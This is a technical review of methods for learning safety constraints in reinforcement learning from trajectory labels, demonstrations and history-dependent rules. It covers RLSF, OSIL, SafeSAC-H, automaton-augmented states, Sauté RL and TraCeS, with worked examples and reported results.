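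Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to shrink with more data or shorter segments, but more data from the same policy would leave the share at 30%. A safer policy would help, because 40 more occurrences in safe runs would raise φ* to 0.5, which RLSF permits. But a policy penalized for cruising may stop cruising, and then the evaluator never sees the safe runs that would correct the error. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this feedback loop is why RLSF becomes too conservative if it discards old labels after about two rounds. The opposite error tends to correct itself, since a policy that wrongly treats a region as safe will go there and receive an "unsafe" label.

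### What the learned factor measures

The optimum φ* is the share of a pair's occurrences that fall in safe segments. This differs from the probability that the step itself is safe, and multiplying these shares would count the same danger many times. If one run in ten contains a dangerous step and the harmless pairs are spread evenly over all runs, each harmless pair has φ* = 0.9. A run of 100 harmless steps is certainly safe, but the product of its φ* values is about 0.00003. RLSF uses the product only to derive the loss, without ever computing it, and afterwards turns each φ* into a cost of 0 or 1.

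Harmless steps are more likely to be labelled unsafe in longer segments. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability q, independently of the others. A harmless step in a segment of k steps then has probability (1 − q)^(k−1) of being in a safe segment, because the other k − 1 steps must all be safe. For q = 0.1%, this probability is above one half for segments of up to 693 steps. For q = 1%, the limit is 69 steps, and with longer segments RLSF would forbid everything. This problem is smaller when violations cluster in a few runs, because more runs then contain no violations.

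Long segments also make it harder to tell a failure from a state that makes failure inevitable, as Qadri and colleagues found for expert demonstrations. When each run gets a single label, a state from which a crash is inevitable occurs only in unsafe runs, so its factor is 0, like the crash's. The evaluator can mark the crash alone as unsafe if each step has its own label.

### Why the errors are cautious, if the labels are right

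If every label is correct, a dangerous pair never occurs in a safe segment, so its φ* is 0 and its learned cost is 1, equal to its true cost. A harmless pair has a true cost of 0 and a learned cost of 0 or 1. The learned cost is therefore never below the true cost, so a policy that keeps its expected learned cost within the limit also keeps its expected true cost within it. Chirra and colleagues prove this and show that the excess in the learned cost comes entirely from harmless pairs to which RLSF wrongly assigns a cost of 1.

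Besides correct labels, the proof requires every state-action pair to appear in the labelled data. For a pair that never appears, φ* is undefined (0/0), and a neural network will output a value based on similar pairs. The proof also assumes that φ reaches its optimum separately for each pair. A real network smooths its output, so a small dangerous region surrounded by harmless states may get a factor above one half.

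The exact formula for the excess requires binary costs, but the guarantee would hold for any true cost between 0 and 1, because the learned cost of a dangerous pair is 1. It would fail if some step had a true cost of 5. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so unless the limit is zero, it reveals little about how many runs are free of violations.

One wrong "safe" label usually does little harm to the learned cost. If a dangerous pair occurs in 100 segments and one of them is mislabeled, φ* is 0.01 and the pair stays forbidden. But if the pair has occurred only once, a wrong label raises φ* to 1 and the pair is permitted. Systematic errors are worse because more data doesn't correct them. If a robot brushes against an obstacle for a tenth of a second and the evaluator misses this six times in ten, φ* is 0.6 however many runs she watches, unless the same segments contain other violations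 that she does notice.

The product form fails when an evaluator counts violations. If she tolerates one tight merge per run but not two, her verdicts fail the swap test. Suppose 80 of the first 100 tight merges are the only one in their run. Then φ* is 0.8, and RLSF permits any number of tight merges per run. The policy may then make several in every run, which leads to "unsafe" labels and pushes φ* below one half. RLSF then forbids tight merges altogether, even though the evaluator allows one per run.

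### How well RLSF performed

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. A script produced all the labels from the true cost, so they contained no errors. The comparison policy used PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learning algorithm, with access to the true cost. The table shows ten of the robot tasks. The second figure in each pair is the percentage of steps that broke the constraint for the first six tasks, where no violation is acceptable, and the average cost per run for the other four, where the limit is in brackets.

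| Task | Steps per label | Runs shown to evaluator | Reward / violations, true cost known | Reward / violations, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 500 | 890 | 45.3 / 0.40% | 36.4 / 1.90% |
| Car, circle | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 / 0.84% | 9.4 / 0.54% |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | 647 | 22.6 / 3.91% | 16.1 / 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2,787 / 0.42% | 2,113 / 0.06% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1,705 / 0.19% | 1,409 / 0.29% |
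| Walker | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 / 0.16% | 2,783 / 0.05% |
| Point robot, reach goals (40) | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 |
| Car, reach goals (40) | 1 | 3,867 | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 |
| Point robot, push a box (35) | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 |
| Car, push a box (35) | 1 | 3,368 | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 |

The figures for the policy trained with the known cost come from the best of several training runs, while those for RLSF are averages over six, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF. Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF reached about 80% of the other policy's reward on seven of the 11 tasks. Two methods in an earlier style, which imitate acceptable trajectories and avoid the rest, generally did much worse, even though they received a label for every trajectory.

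The first six tasks show that one label per run can be enough, but each has a simple constraint on either the robot's position or its speed. In the last four tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, and Chirra and colleagues had to label every step. The product then has a single factor, so there is no need to infer which step was unsafe. At 1,000 steps per run, the point robot's goal task needed about 7.9 million labels. When they tried longer segments on this task, RLSF overestimated the cost much more and performed significantly worse.

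The Walker's violation rate of 0.05% does not show how many of its runs were safe. If each run lasts the full 1,000 steps, anything from 0.05% to 50% of runs could contain a violation, depending on how the violations cluster.

RLSF limits queries by showing the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. It identifies unfamiliar states by grouping similar states and counting how often each group has appeared. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and worked better than choosing 2,000 trajectories at random or choosing those where the classifier was least certain.

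Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the cost limit on the car's circle task to counter the excess caution. This improved performance, but the safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

The driving scenarios were a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The cost function penalized leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding and coming too close to another vehicle. Here too, every step had its own label, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that almost any longer segment would have contained a violation. The RLSF policy was about as safe as the one given the true cost function, and far safer than one that only maximized reward.

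Chirra and colleagues used the costs learned with the point robot to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. They had left each robot's own speed and acceleration out of the classifier's inputs, so it used only the surroundings. On the circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with 0.18% violations, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when it trained with the true cost. On the goal task, where the cost limit was 40, it earned 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9. Leaving out speed helps the transfer, but the learned cost then cannot represent a rule such as "slow down near the edge".

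### Learning from a few bad trajectories

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) presents a different method, which suits an evaluator who objects only to runs with many violations. It assumes a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which earn a high reward but break the constraints by a large margin, and a large mixed set with high rewards and all levels of cost. The steps have no labels, and the algorithm cannot interact with the environment.

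OSIL learns a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1 and adds it up along a trajectory, with later steps counting slightly less. It trains this cost so that a non-preferred trajectory N has a higher total C than a trajectory U from the mixed set, using the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

P(N is worse than U) = exp(C(N)) / (exp(C(N)) + exp(C(U)))

A second loss pushes nearby steps in a trajectory toward similar internal representations. The policy then learns to imitate the mixed set, with a penalty on expected future cost.

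OSIL adds costs, but if we ignore the discounting, this is equivalent to multiplying per-step factors φ = e^(−c). The formula becomes φ(U) / (φ(U) + φ(N)), where φ(U) and φ(N) are each a product over steps. Because c is at most 1, no factor can fall below e^(−1), or about 0.37, so a single step cannot make a trajectory count as unsafe by itself, as it can under RLSF's rule. Adding the same constant to every cost doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the scale of the factors is arbitrary, as it is with expert demonstrations.

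Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on three tasks with speed limits and three navigation tasks. They report that, averaged over the tasks, it was safer than the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8 and about as safe as a method with access to the true rewards and costs. They normally used 50 non-preferred trajectories. When they reduced this to 20, 10 and 5 on one navigation task, the results got steadily worse but stayed better than the competitors' results. OSIL trains on pieces of five steps, and using longer pieces, up to 30 steps, did not improve the results.

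The extended version of *OSIL* (2026) compares the learned total cost of each trajectory with the true total. The two matched well on three tasks and only partly on the other three. The match was partial for the swimming robot, whose non-preferred trajectories had an average cost of 155, compared with 110 in the mixed set. It was good for the walking robot, where the averages were 616 and 125. OSIL still beat its competitors when 20% of the non-preferred trajectories on one task were mislabeled random draws from the mixed set. But when the non-preferred set also included trajectories whose only fault was low reward, neither OSIL nor any competitor learned a safe policy, because a small set of examples no longer showed clearly what to avoid.

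*SafeMIL*, the same researchers' earlier method, compares bags of whole trajectories. If a share α of the mixed set is acceptable, a bag of K random draws contains at least one acceptable trajectory with probability

1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.2 and K = 10, this is 0.89. The product is exact here because Burnwal and colleagues draw the trajectories independently, with replacement. They train the cost function so that a bag of non-preferred trajectories has a higher average total cost than a mixed bag. They report median safety 3.7 times better than the best competitor's.

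## Rules about recent history: why the state and action of one step are not enough

An evaluator may tolerate one tight merge per run but not two, so whether a tight merge is acceptable depends on earlier steps. Such a rule is a history-dependent constraint. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train simulated robots under several of these constraints. One allows a robot to spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps, or three steps, outside a safety zone.

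Engineers of real-time computer systems limit missed deadlines with the same kind of rule. *SAW* (2020) describes the (m, K) constraint, under which at most m of any K consecutive runs of a task may miss their deadlines. The zone rule has m = 3 and K = 20.

### The same steps in a different order

Suppose gusts of wind carry a drone in and out of its zone. Its state is either "inside" or "outside", and its controller always gives the same command. In one run of 100 steps, the drone is outside at steps 10, 35, 60 and 85, which the rule allows. In another, it is outside at steps 10, 11, 12 and 13, which the rule forbids. Both runs contain the same state-action pairs, four outside and 96 inside, so a shared φ gives both of them the score

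φ(outside)^4 × φ(inside)^96

The correct scores are 1 and 0, so the rule fails the order test.

Using a separate φ_t for each step doesn't help. A run with a single outside step is safe wherever that step occurs, so it must score 1, which is possible only if all its factors are 1. Since the outside step can occur at any t, every φ_t must be 1 both inside and outside. The run with four outside steps in a row then also scores 1.

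A learner limited to φ(s, a) must therefore learn a different rule. If φ(outside) = 0, that rule forbids the drone from ever leaving the zone. If φ(outside) = 0.9 and φ(inside) = 1, a trajectory with four outside steps scores 0.66 however they are spaced. A run of 1,000 steps that is outside on every 25th step scores 0.015, although it never comes close to breaking the actual rule.

### Giving each factor a memory

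Low and Kumar repair the product by giving each factor a summary h_t of everything that happened before step t:

φ(τ) = ∏ φ(s_t, h_t, a_t)

After each step, a fixed function computes h_{t+1} from s_t, h_t and a_t. For the zone rule, h_t could list which recent steps were outside the zone. The factor is then 0 if the current step is the fourth outside step in the window and 1 otherwise, and the product of the factors exactly equals the safety of the trajectory.

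A full record of 20 in/out steps has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible values, but checking the rule requires far fewer. Before a violation, the window never holds more than three outside steps, and the memory can drop any outside step that will leave the window before the count could reach four. After a violation, the memory only has to record that one occurred. This leaves 1,140 distinct memories, the number of ways to choose 3 steps out of 20, plus one that means "already violated". For a rule that allows two late tasks in any 300, the same calculation gives 44,850 plus one.

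With memory, per-step factors can also express some rules that seemed to allow an unsafe step. For example, one standard lets a car touch the lane marking if it is back in its lane within a second. If h_t records how long the car has been on the marking, we can define a step as unsafe only when that time exceeds one second. A trajectory is then safe exactly when all its steps are.

Low and Kumar's safety model has to learn its own summary of the history because it is trained only on trajectories labeled safe or unsafe. It uses a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as the summary. This list starts as all zeros. At each step the network takes in s_t, h_t and a_t, and outputs log φ and the next summary. The log φ values add up to the logarithm of the trajectory's safety score, and training adjusts the network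 so that these scores match the labels. The recurrent network in TraCeS, by Low and colleagues, has two layers with only four numbers each, but the rules in that case limit a total, so a simple count is a sufficient summary.

Low and Kumar argue that hidden dependence on history is common because designers choose the state before they know every safety requirement. If the safety model is separate, designers can add newly discovered unsafe patterns to its training data without changing the original state.

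### Adding an automaton to the state

A designer who can state the rule exactly doesn't need to learn h_t. She can instead write a finite automaton, which is a finite list of memory states and a table that gives the next memory state for each event. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) builds safety constraints this way. Each step is translated into a symbol, such as "left" or "right", and the automaton uses that symbol to move to its next state. Some of its states mark violations.

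One of their rules forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row in an Atari video game. If the only directions are left and right, eight automaton states are enough: a start state, three that count left moves, three that count right moves, and one for a violation. The agent receives the automaton's current state q along with the game's state s, and q determines how many more times in a row the agent can move left without breaking the rule.

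In *LANTERN* (2026), the combined state (s, q) moves to (s′, q′) with the ordinary probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton enters q′ after s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022) explains that a history-dependent reward becomes Markovian on these combined states if an automaton can encode the task. A safety rule becomes Markovian in the same way. Its factor is 0 when the automaton enters a violation state and 1 otherwise, so the backward recursion for a known safe set works unchanged on the combined states.

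That recursion takes more computation with the larger state. Under the zone rule, a robot on a floor of 10,000 grid cells has 11.4 million combinations of cell and memory that are still safe. Some rules also have no exact finite automaton. For example, a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps depends on 50 continuous speeds, so a designer has to round them first. Quint and colleagues do this for a rule that limits the total effort of a robot's joints.

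A known automaton can also block actions before they cause a violation. Quint and colleagues simulate the automaton one step ahead, and if the agent's preferred action would break the rule, they substitute its next-best choice. This works only if some permitted action always exists, and the drone would have none in a strong gust. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) enforces known rules about the past by masking forbidden actions, and proves that an agent trained this way can still learn any optimal policy that satisfies the rules.

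Quint and colleagues also tested whether giving an agent the automaton's state helps it learn. On 12 simulated robot tasks, agents that received the state finished training with fewer violations than agents without it on nine tasks, and with higher reward on seven. But the rule in these tasks was to avoid touching hazards, and the automaton tracked how close the nearest hazard was, which the robot's sensors already measured. The results therefore show that a convenient summary can speed up learning, but not how much an agent gains from remembering the past.

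### What independence means with a memory

Low and Kumar write that their network's architecture "implies" that the labels ψ_t of different steps are conditionally independent, given each step's state, summary and action. This is true of the model, because it computes one number per step and multiplies them, but no architecture can make the real labels independent.

The summary h_t is computed from earlier states and actions, so it adds no information to the trajectory. It lets each label depend on earlier steps as well as on its own state and action, but it can't reveal a hidden common cause. In the example of the dead blind-spot sensor, the labels are just as dependent with h_t as without it.

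The product can still give the right answer in that case if the factors take on a different meaning. The network can use h_t to recognize the first step of a trip and output the chain rule's factors, which are 0.9 for that step and 1 for every later step. Training on labels for whole trajectories permits this solution because it rewards any set of factors whose product is right. TraCeS, by Low and colleagues, drops the independence claim and defines each factor as the predicted safety of the trajectory up to this step divided by its predicted safety up to the previous step.

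If the factors are instead the separate probabilities of the steps, h_t must keep everything that the rule needs. Suppose a network's summary no longer shows whether the drone was recently outside for three steps or for none, and both are equally likely. The drone spends the next three steps outside. If it had already used up its allowance, all three steps break the rule, and otherwise none does. Each step is therefore safe with probability 0.5, and so is the whole stretch, but the product is 0.5³ = 0.125. The missing history affects all three steps, so it acts as a common cause, like the dead sensor.

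### From a safety model to a policy

Low and Kumar use their safety model in an algorithm called SafeSAC-H. It extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard learning algorithm on which SafeQIL also builds, and the H stands for the history summary. They derive it through control as inference, which turns the choice of actions into a question about probabilities. Besides the safety label ψ_t, each step gets a second binary variable O_t, with

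P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

Here r is the reward, which must be at most 0 for this to be a probability. A high reward makes O_t = 1 more likely, so O_t = 1 loosely means that the step went well. We then ask which trajectories are probable, given that every O_t and every ψ_t equals 1. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the answer is

P(τ | all O_t = 1, all ψ_t = 1) ∝ μ(s_0) ∏ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t)) × φ(τ)

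The last two parts also appear in the formula for an expert's demonstrations, where log φ likewise acted as an extra reward.

Using this distribution directly would be dangerous when the environment is random, because it assumes good luck. Suppose a drone can take a detour, which is always safe and has a reward of −3, or a shortcut with a reward of 0. The air is calm one day in ten, and then the shortcut is safe and φ = 1. On other days φ = e^(−10). The shortcut's weight is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × e^(−10) = 0.100, and the detour's is e^(−3) = 0.050. A drone that follows the distribution takes the shortcut two times in three, although the shortcut is almost certainly unsafe on nine days out of ten. This happens because conditioning on a safe outcome makes calm air more probable in the calculation, even though the drone can't control the weather.

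*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference. The remedy, which *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) sets out, is variational inference. It keeps the environment's true probabilities and changes only the policy, looking for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the distribution above. Low and Kumar measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of two distributions. The environment's probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so the policy has to maximize

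E[Σ (r(s_t, a_t) + log φ(s_t, h_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t, h_t))]

The last term rewards variety in the choice of actions. In the example, the shortcut now has an average value of −9 and the detour −3, so the drone takes the shortcut about once in 400 trips.

SafeSAC-H splits this sum between two learned functions. Q_R(s, h, a) estimates the future reward, including the bonus for variety, and Q_ψ(s, h, a) estimates the future sum of log φ. The policy maximizes the average of

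Q_R + λ Q_ψ − α log π

where λ sets the weight of safety and α sets the weight of variety. The two functions and the policy all receive h. A drone that has used up its three outside steps can therefore turn back early, while one that has used none can cut a corner from the same position.

The algorithm can also learn from old data by running the safety model over stored trajectories and attaching the summary and the factor to every step. When training Q_ψ, the paper's pseudocode adds up φ instead of log φ. This contradicts the derivation and is probably a misprint. If implemented as written, it would cap the penalty for a single violation at 1, even if the violation is certain.

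### From an average product to an average sum

The designer wants at least a share d of the policy's trajectories to be safe, which in terms of the model means

E[∏ φ(s_t, h_t, a_t)] ≥ d

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms work with averages of sums, so Low and Kumar replace this condition with one on log φ. The step relies on Jensen's inequality. The graph of the logarithm lies below each of its tangents, so for any positive x and m,

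log x ≤ log m + (x − m) / m

Let x be the score φ(τ) of a random trajectory and m be its average, E[φ(τ)]. When we average both sides over trajectories, the last term becomes zero, which leaves

E[log φ(τ)] ≤ log E[φ(τ)]

Hence, if

E[Σ log φ(s_t, h_t, a_t)] ≥ log d

then log E[φ(τ)] is also at least log d, and the original condition holds.

A policy can meet the original target and still fail the new condition. Suppose 95% of trajectories score 1 and 5% score e^(−7), which is about 0.0009. The average score is about 0.95, above a target of d = 0.9. But the average logarithm is 0.05 × (−7) = −0.35, which is below log 0.9 ≈ −0.105, so the policy fails. To pass, it could score e^(−7) on at most 1.5% of its trajectories, which in effect raises the target from 90% to 98.5%.

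How strict the condition is depends on how the scores are distributed. If every trajectory scored 0.9, the policy would just meet both conditions. If the safety model were more confident about violations and scored them e^(−20), the policy could produce them on only 0.5% of its trajectories. Greater confidence about violations therefore makes the requirement stricter even if d stays the same.

SafeSAC-H uses the new condition to adjust λ during training. It divides both sides by the number of steps so it can estimate the average from individual recent steps instead of complete trajectories. For d = 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the average of log φ per step must be at least −0.000105. λ rises when the average is below this threshold, making the policy more cautious, and falls when the average is above it.

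### Tests on nine tasks

Low and Kumar tested SafeSAC-H on nine simulated tasks. Each had a history-dependent rule that neither the safety model nor the policy was told:

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Walker | Average speed over the last 50 steps stays below a limit |
| HalfCheetah | Moving average of forward speed stays below a limit |
| Hopper | Moving average of vertical speed stays below a limit |
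| Ball and car, circle (two tasks) | Outside the zone for at most 15% of the last 20 steps |
| Ball and car, run (two tasks) | Outside the zone or too fast for at most 15% of the last 20 steps |
| Navigation | At most one step in a dangerous area during the whole run |
| Air conditioning | Server room never too hot for two steps in a row |

For each task, about 400,000 trajectories were collected from an unconstrained SAC agent while it was learning. A script labelled these trajectories and shorter pieces of them. The trained safety models classified 97% to 99% of trajectories correctly.

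No person could label that many trajectories, and anyone who can write the labelling script already knows the rule and could build the memory by hand. The experiments are best understood as a test of whether a network can learn the right memory from labels alone, and the high accuracy suggests that it can. However, accuracy on an unconstrained agent's trajectories doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new policy's, because training the new policy for reward may lead it to the cases where the model wrongly predicts safety.

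Low and Kumar therefore judged the policies by the true rules. The target was for 90% of trajectories to obey the rule throughout. They ran 100 test trajectories at regular intervals and repeated the training with 10 random seeds. They report that SafeSAC-H learned safe policies with good rewards, while plain SAC got higher rewards but was unsafe. On the Walker and Hopper tasks, SafeSAC-H got higher rewards than SAC during the first 200,000 steps, because it could start with the data already collected for the safety model.

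One variant removed h from the policy and both value functions but kept it in the safety model. It did worse than the full algorithm on Walker, Hopper and the car's circle task, but performed decently on almost all tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state often indicates what the recent history was like. A policy without memory can also follow a simpler, stricter rule, although it then can't use the leeway that the original rule allows. For example, a robot that never exceeds the speed limit can't exceed it on average, and one that never leaves the zone can't be outside for four steps in 20.

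None of the variants used a safety model without memory, so the experiments show what memory adds to the policy, but not how much worse the whole method would be with the plain product ∏ φ(s_t, a_t).

Another variant, which adjusted λ using the original condition on the average product, missed the 90% target on all seven robot tasks. Low and Kumar conclude that it set λ too low. In the example with 5% of trajectories at e^(−7), the original condition would lower λ and the logarithmic one would raise it. The logarithmic condition is stricter, so it also leaves a margin for the safety model's mistakes. If the model slightly overestimates safety, a policy that meets the 90% target exactly according to the model will fall short of it under the true rule.

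## Limits on a running total: factors that depend on what has already been spent

When a rule limits a running total, every mistake counts until the run ends, whereas a mistake stops counting after 20 steps if the rule covers only the last 20. Suppose a robot's total rises by 1 for each step in a restricted zone, and its run is safe if the total is at most 25. The first 25 such steps leave the run safe and the 26th makes it unsafe, even if the state and action are the same each time.

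This rule passes the order test, because the order of the steps does not affect the total, but it fails the swap test. If a run has 24 costly steps and two further steps that vary, it is safe when at most one of the two is costly and unsafe when both are. The swap test therefore compares 1 × 0, from the runs where neither or both are costly, with 1 × 1, from the two runs where only one is.

A product with one shared φ can only approximate the limit with a gradual decline. If each costly step has a factor of 0.973, a run with 10 costly steps scores 0.76 and a run that just reaches the limit scores 0.5, though both should score 1. A run with 50 costly steps scores 0.25 but should score 0.

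### Tracking the remaining budget

The factor needs only one extra number, the total so far. With a limit of 25, this number can take 27 values, which are the whole numbers from 0 to 25 and a value for "over the limit". The factor is 0 if the step takes the total over the limit and 1 otherwise, and the product of the factors exactly equals the safety of the trajectory.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z_t to the state. It starts at the limit d and changes by

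z_{t+1} = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ

where l is the safety cost and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1 this is ordinary subtraction. With γ below 1, later costs count for less, and dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to match. The agent pays a large penalty at every step on which the budget is below zero. As the penalty grows without limit, the problem approaches one in which the agent must stay within budget with probability 1. The best policy depends on both s_t and z_t, so an agent with plenty of budget left can take a shortcut that it would avoid when the budget is nearly gone.

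A trained agent may still fall short of this goal. Low and colleagues tested a version of Sauté RL on 12 simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its average cost exceeded the limit on three of them.

As with an automaton's memory, the backward recursion works on the combined states if the probabilities of the next state are known. But the number of combined states grows with the limit. A project budget of a million euros, counted in single euros, multiplies the number of states by about a million. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) prove that any algorithm for this calculation has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

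### A limit on the average

Most constrained reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. This is a soft constraint, because individual runs may exceed the limit. For example, if half the runs cost 0 and half cost 50, the average is 25, which satisfies a limit of 30 even though half the runs exceed it.

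The share could be even higher. If 25 of every 26 runs cost 26 and the other costs 0, the average is still 25, but 96% of runs exceed 25. If we know only the average, we can be sure that at most 10% of runs cost 26 or more only when that average is 2.6 or less.

Minimizing the average can also lead to the wrong choice. In Haase and Kiefer's example, someone who doesn't want to be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. Suppose the walk always takes 28 minutes, while the bus takes 10 minutes on four days in five and 40 on the fifth. The bus averages 16 minutes, but someone with 30 minutes available has to walk to be sure of arriving on time.

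A limit on the average total does not control single actions either. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a check while the agent is running. The check uses the remaining budget and time to set a maximum cost for the next action, and changes any action that would exceed it.

### Learning an average limit from demonstrations

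Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer a limit on an average from the behaviour of an expert who obeys it. Their example is a rule against using more than 3 units of energy, which applies to every run as a hard constraint but only to the average over runs as a soft one.

The reward is known, as in the earlier work on demonstrations. Gaurav and colleagues fix the limit β and learn a cost c(s, a) for each step. Fixing β loses nothing in principle, because doubling both the costs and the limit leaves the constraint unchanged. The method alternates between two tasks:

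1. Find the policy with the highest reward among those whose average total cost is at most β, and add it to a collection.
2. Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost at or below β.

If a policy stays within the limit and earns more reward than the expert, the second task puts it over the limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this process ends with the expert's behaviour if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly the expert's average reward.

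The proof also shows that a cost can reproduce the expert's behaviour without being the real constraint, because the cost it uses is proportional to the reward. Suppose the expert earns 50 per run and β is 10. If each step costs a fifth of its reward, the expert's average cost is 10, and every policy that earns more is over the limit. No policy within the limit can then earn more than the expert, even though this cost contains no information about danger.

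The practical algorithm replaces the lowest-cost policy in the second task with a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far. The mixture is easier to compute, but the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge.

Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' method and a baseline built on GAIL, using two grid worlds, two versions of a pole-balancing task and two simulated robots. Their learned costs were the closest to the true ones on all six tasks, with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.41 for Anwar and colleagues' method. On five tasks, their learned policy also visited states in proportions closest to the expert's. On HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method came closer.

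They also used recordings of German motorway traffic, for which nobody knows the true constraint. The learned rule required a larger gap at higher speeds. Measured between the centres of the two cars, the gap was about 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second and 125 to 150 metres at 40, or about three to four seconds of driving. From a second set of recordings, which showed lane changes, the method learned that a car far from its target lane should move only towards it. Neither competing method found a satisfactory constraint from the lane-change recordings.

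None of this gives a probability that a trajectory is safe. The method enforces only the average, and an expert that uses 3 units of energy on average might use 3 on every run, or 0 on half the runs and 6 on the other half. Gaurav and colleagues leave limits that hold with a stated probability to future work.

Multiplying per-step factors based on the learned costs would be a mistake, because the limit β applies to their total. The costs lie between 0 and 1, and Gaurav and colleagues suggest that they can also be read as "safeness values". Suppose β is 3 and we treat 1 − c as a feasibility factor. A run with ten steps of cost 0.3 scores 0.7^10 ≈ 0.028, and a run with three steps of cost 1 scores 0, but both have a total cost of exactly 3, which is within the limit.

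### Factors from successive prefixes

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, learns a limit on the total when both the step costs and the limit are unknown. Its training data consists of prefixes, each with a single label for whether the run has been safe so far. Let F_t be the model's estimate of the probability that the prefix ending at step t is safe. The first factor is F_0, and each later factor is

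φ_t = F_t / F_{t−1}

When we multiply the factors, each score in a denominator cancels the same score in the numerator before it:

F_0 × (F_1 / F_0) × (F_2 / F_1) × … × (F_T / F_{T−1}) = F_T

For example, suppose the scores after five steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.03. The factors are 0.98, 0.99, 1, 0.31 and 0.10, and their product is 0.03, apart from rounding. The product equals the final score by algebra, so this needs no independence assumption and works for any positive scores. For the same reason, the product can't be more accurate than the model's score for the whole run.

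Each factor lies between 0 and 1 only if the score never rises. Low and colleagues justify this with monotone violation, meaning that later actions cannot undo a violation. A running total has this property when costs are never negative, because a total above 25 then stays there.

Monotone violation is sufficient here because the recorded states and actions fully determine whether the total is over the limit. With an incomplete record, a score could rise even though no violation had been undone. In the example of the dead blind-spot sensor, a lane change scores 0.9 while nobody knows whether the sensor works. If a light then shows that the sensor has worked throughout, the score rises to 1, so the factor for that step is 1.11.

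The network keeps a running summary of the past, as in Low and Kumar's earlier model. A second network takes the summary before and after each step and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over log φ_t. This distribution allows only negative values, so the score cannot rise. Training uses the standard loss for yes/no labels, applied to the product of the factors up to each labelled step.

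On long tasks, with a label every 20 steps, the violation must have happened between steps 400 and 420 if the first is labelled "safe" and the second "unsafe". The model trains first on an existing collection of labelled runs, then on new runs from the policy as it improves. To use fewer labels, Low and colleagues choose the runs whose predicted total varies most, relative to its average, across repeated samples of the factors.

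### What the surrogate cost measures

Each step then has the surrogate cost −log φ_t. These costs sum to −log F_T, so an ordinary algorithm for limiting average costs can use them. As in SafeSAC-H, the policy also takes the summary of the past as input.

Low and colleagues warn that these credits do not recover the hidden true costs. If the limit is 25 and each costly step has a true cost of 1, a perfect model would assign a surrogate cost of 0 to the first 25 costly steps and a very large one to the 26th. Later costly steps need not add anything, since the run is already unsafe. In the experiments, the surrogate cost typically peaked near the step where the true total crossed the limit. A designer who later lowers the limit from 25 to 10 therefore can't reuse the learned credits and needs new labels.

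Estimating the costs and the limit separately would not remove the ambiguity. The baseline in the experiments does this by predicting

P(safe) = σ(b − Σ c(s_t, a_t))

where σ is the sigmoid function and b is the estimated limit. Adding the same amount to the limit and to the total cost leaves every prediction unchanged. For runs of 100 steps, raising b by 10 and each step's cost by 0.1 has no effect.

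### The bound on the Jensen gap

Like SafeSAC-H, TraCeS replaces the target of a share d of safe runs with a stricter condition on the average logarithm. The budget for the average total surrogate cost is −log d, or 0.105 for d = 0.9. The Jensen gap, log E[F_T] − E[log F_T], measures how much stricter the new condition is. Low and colleagues prove that if every run scores at least ε, then

gap ≤ Var(F_T) / (2ε²)

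The proof approximates the logarithm by its tangent at the average score. The error depends on the logarithm's second derivative, which is at most 1/ε² in size when scores are at least ε.

The bound is useful when all the scores are fairly high. If half the runs score 0.8 and half score 1, the variance is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0078, close to the true gap of 0.0062.

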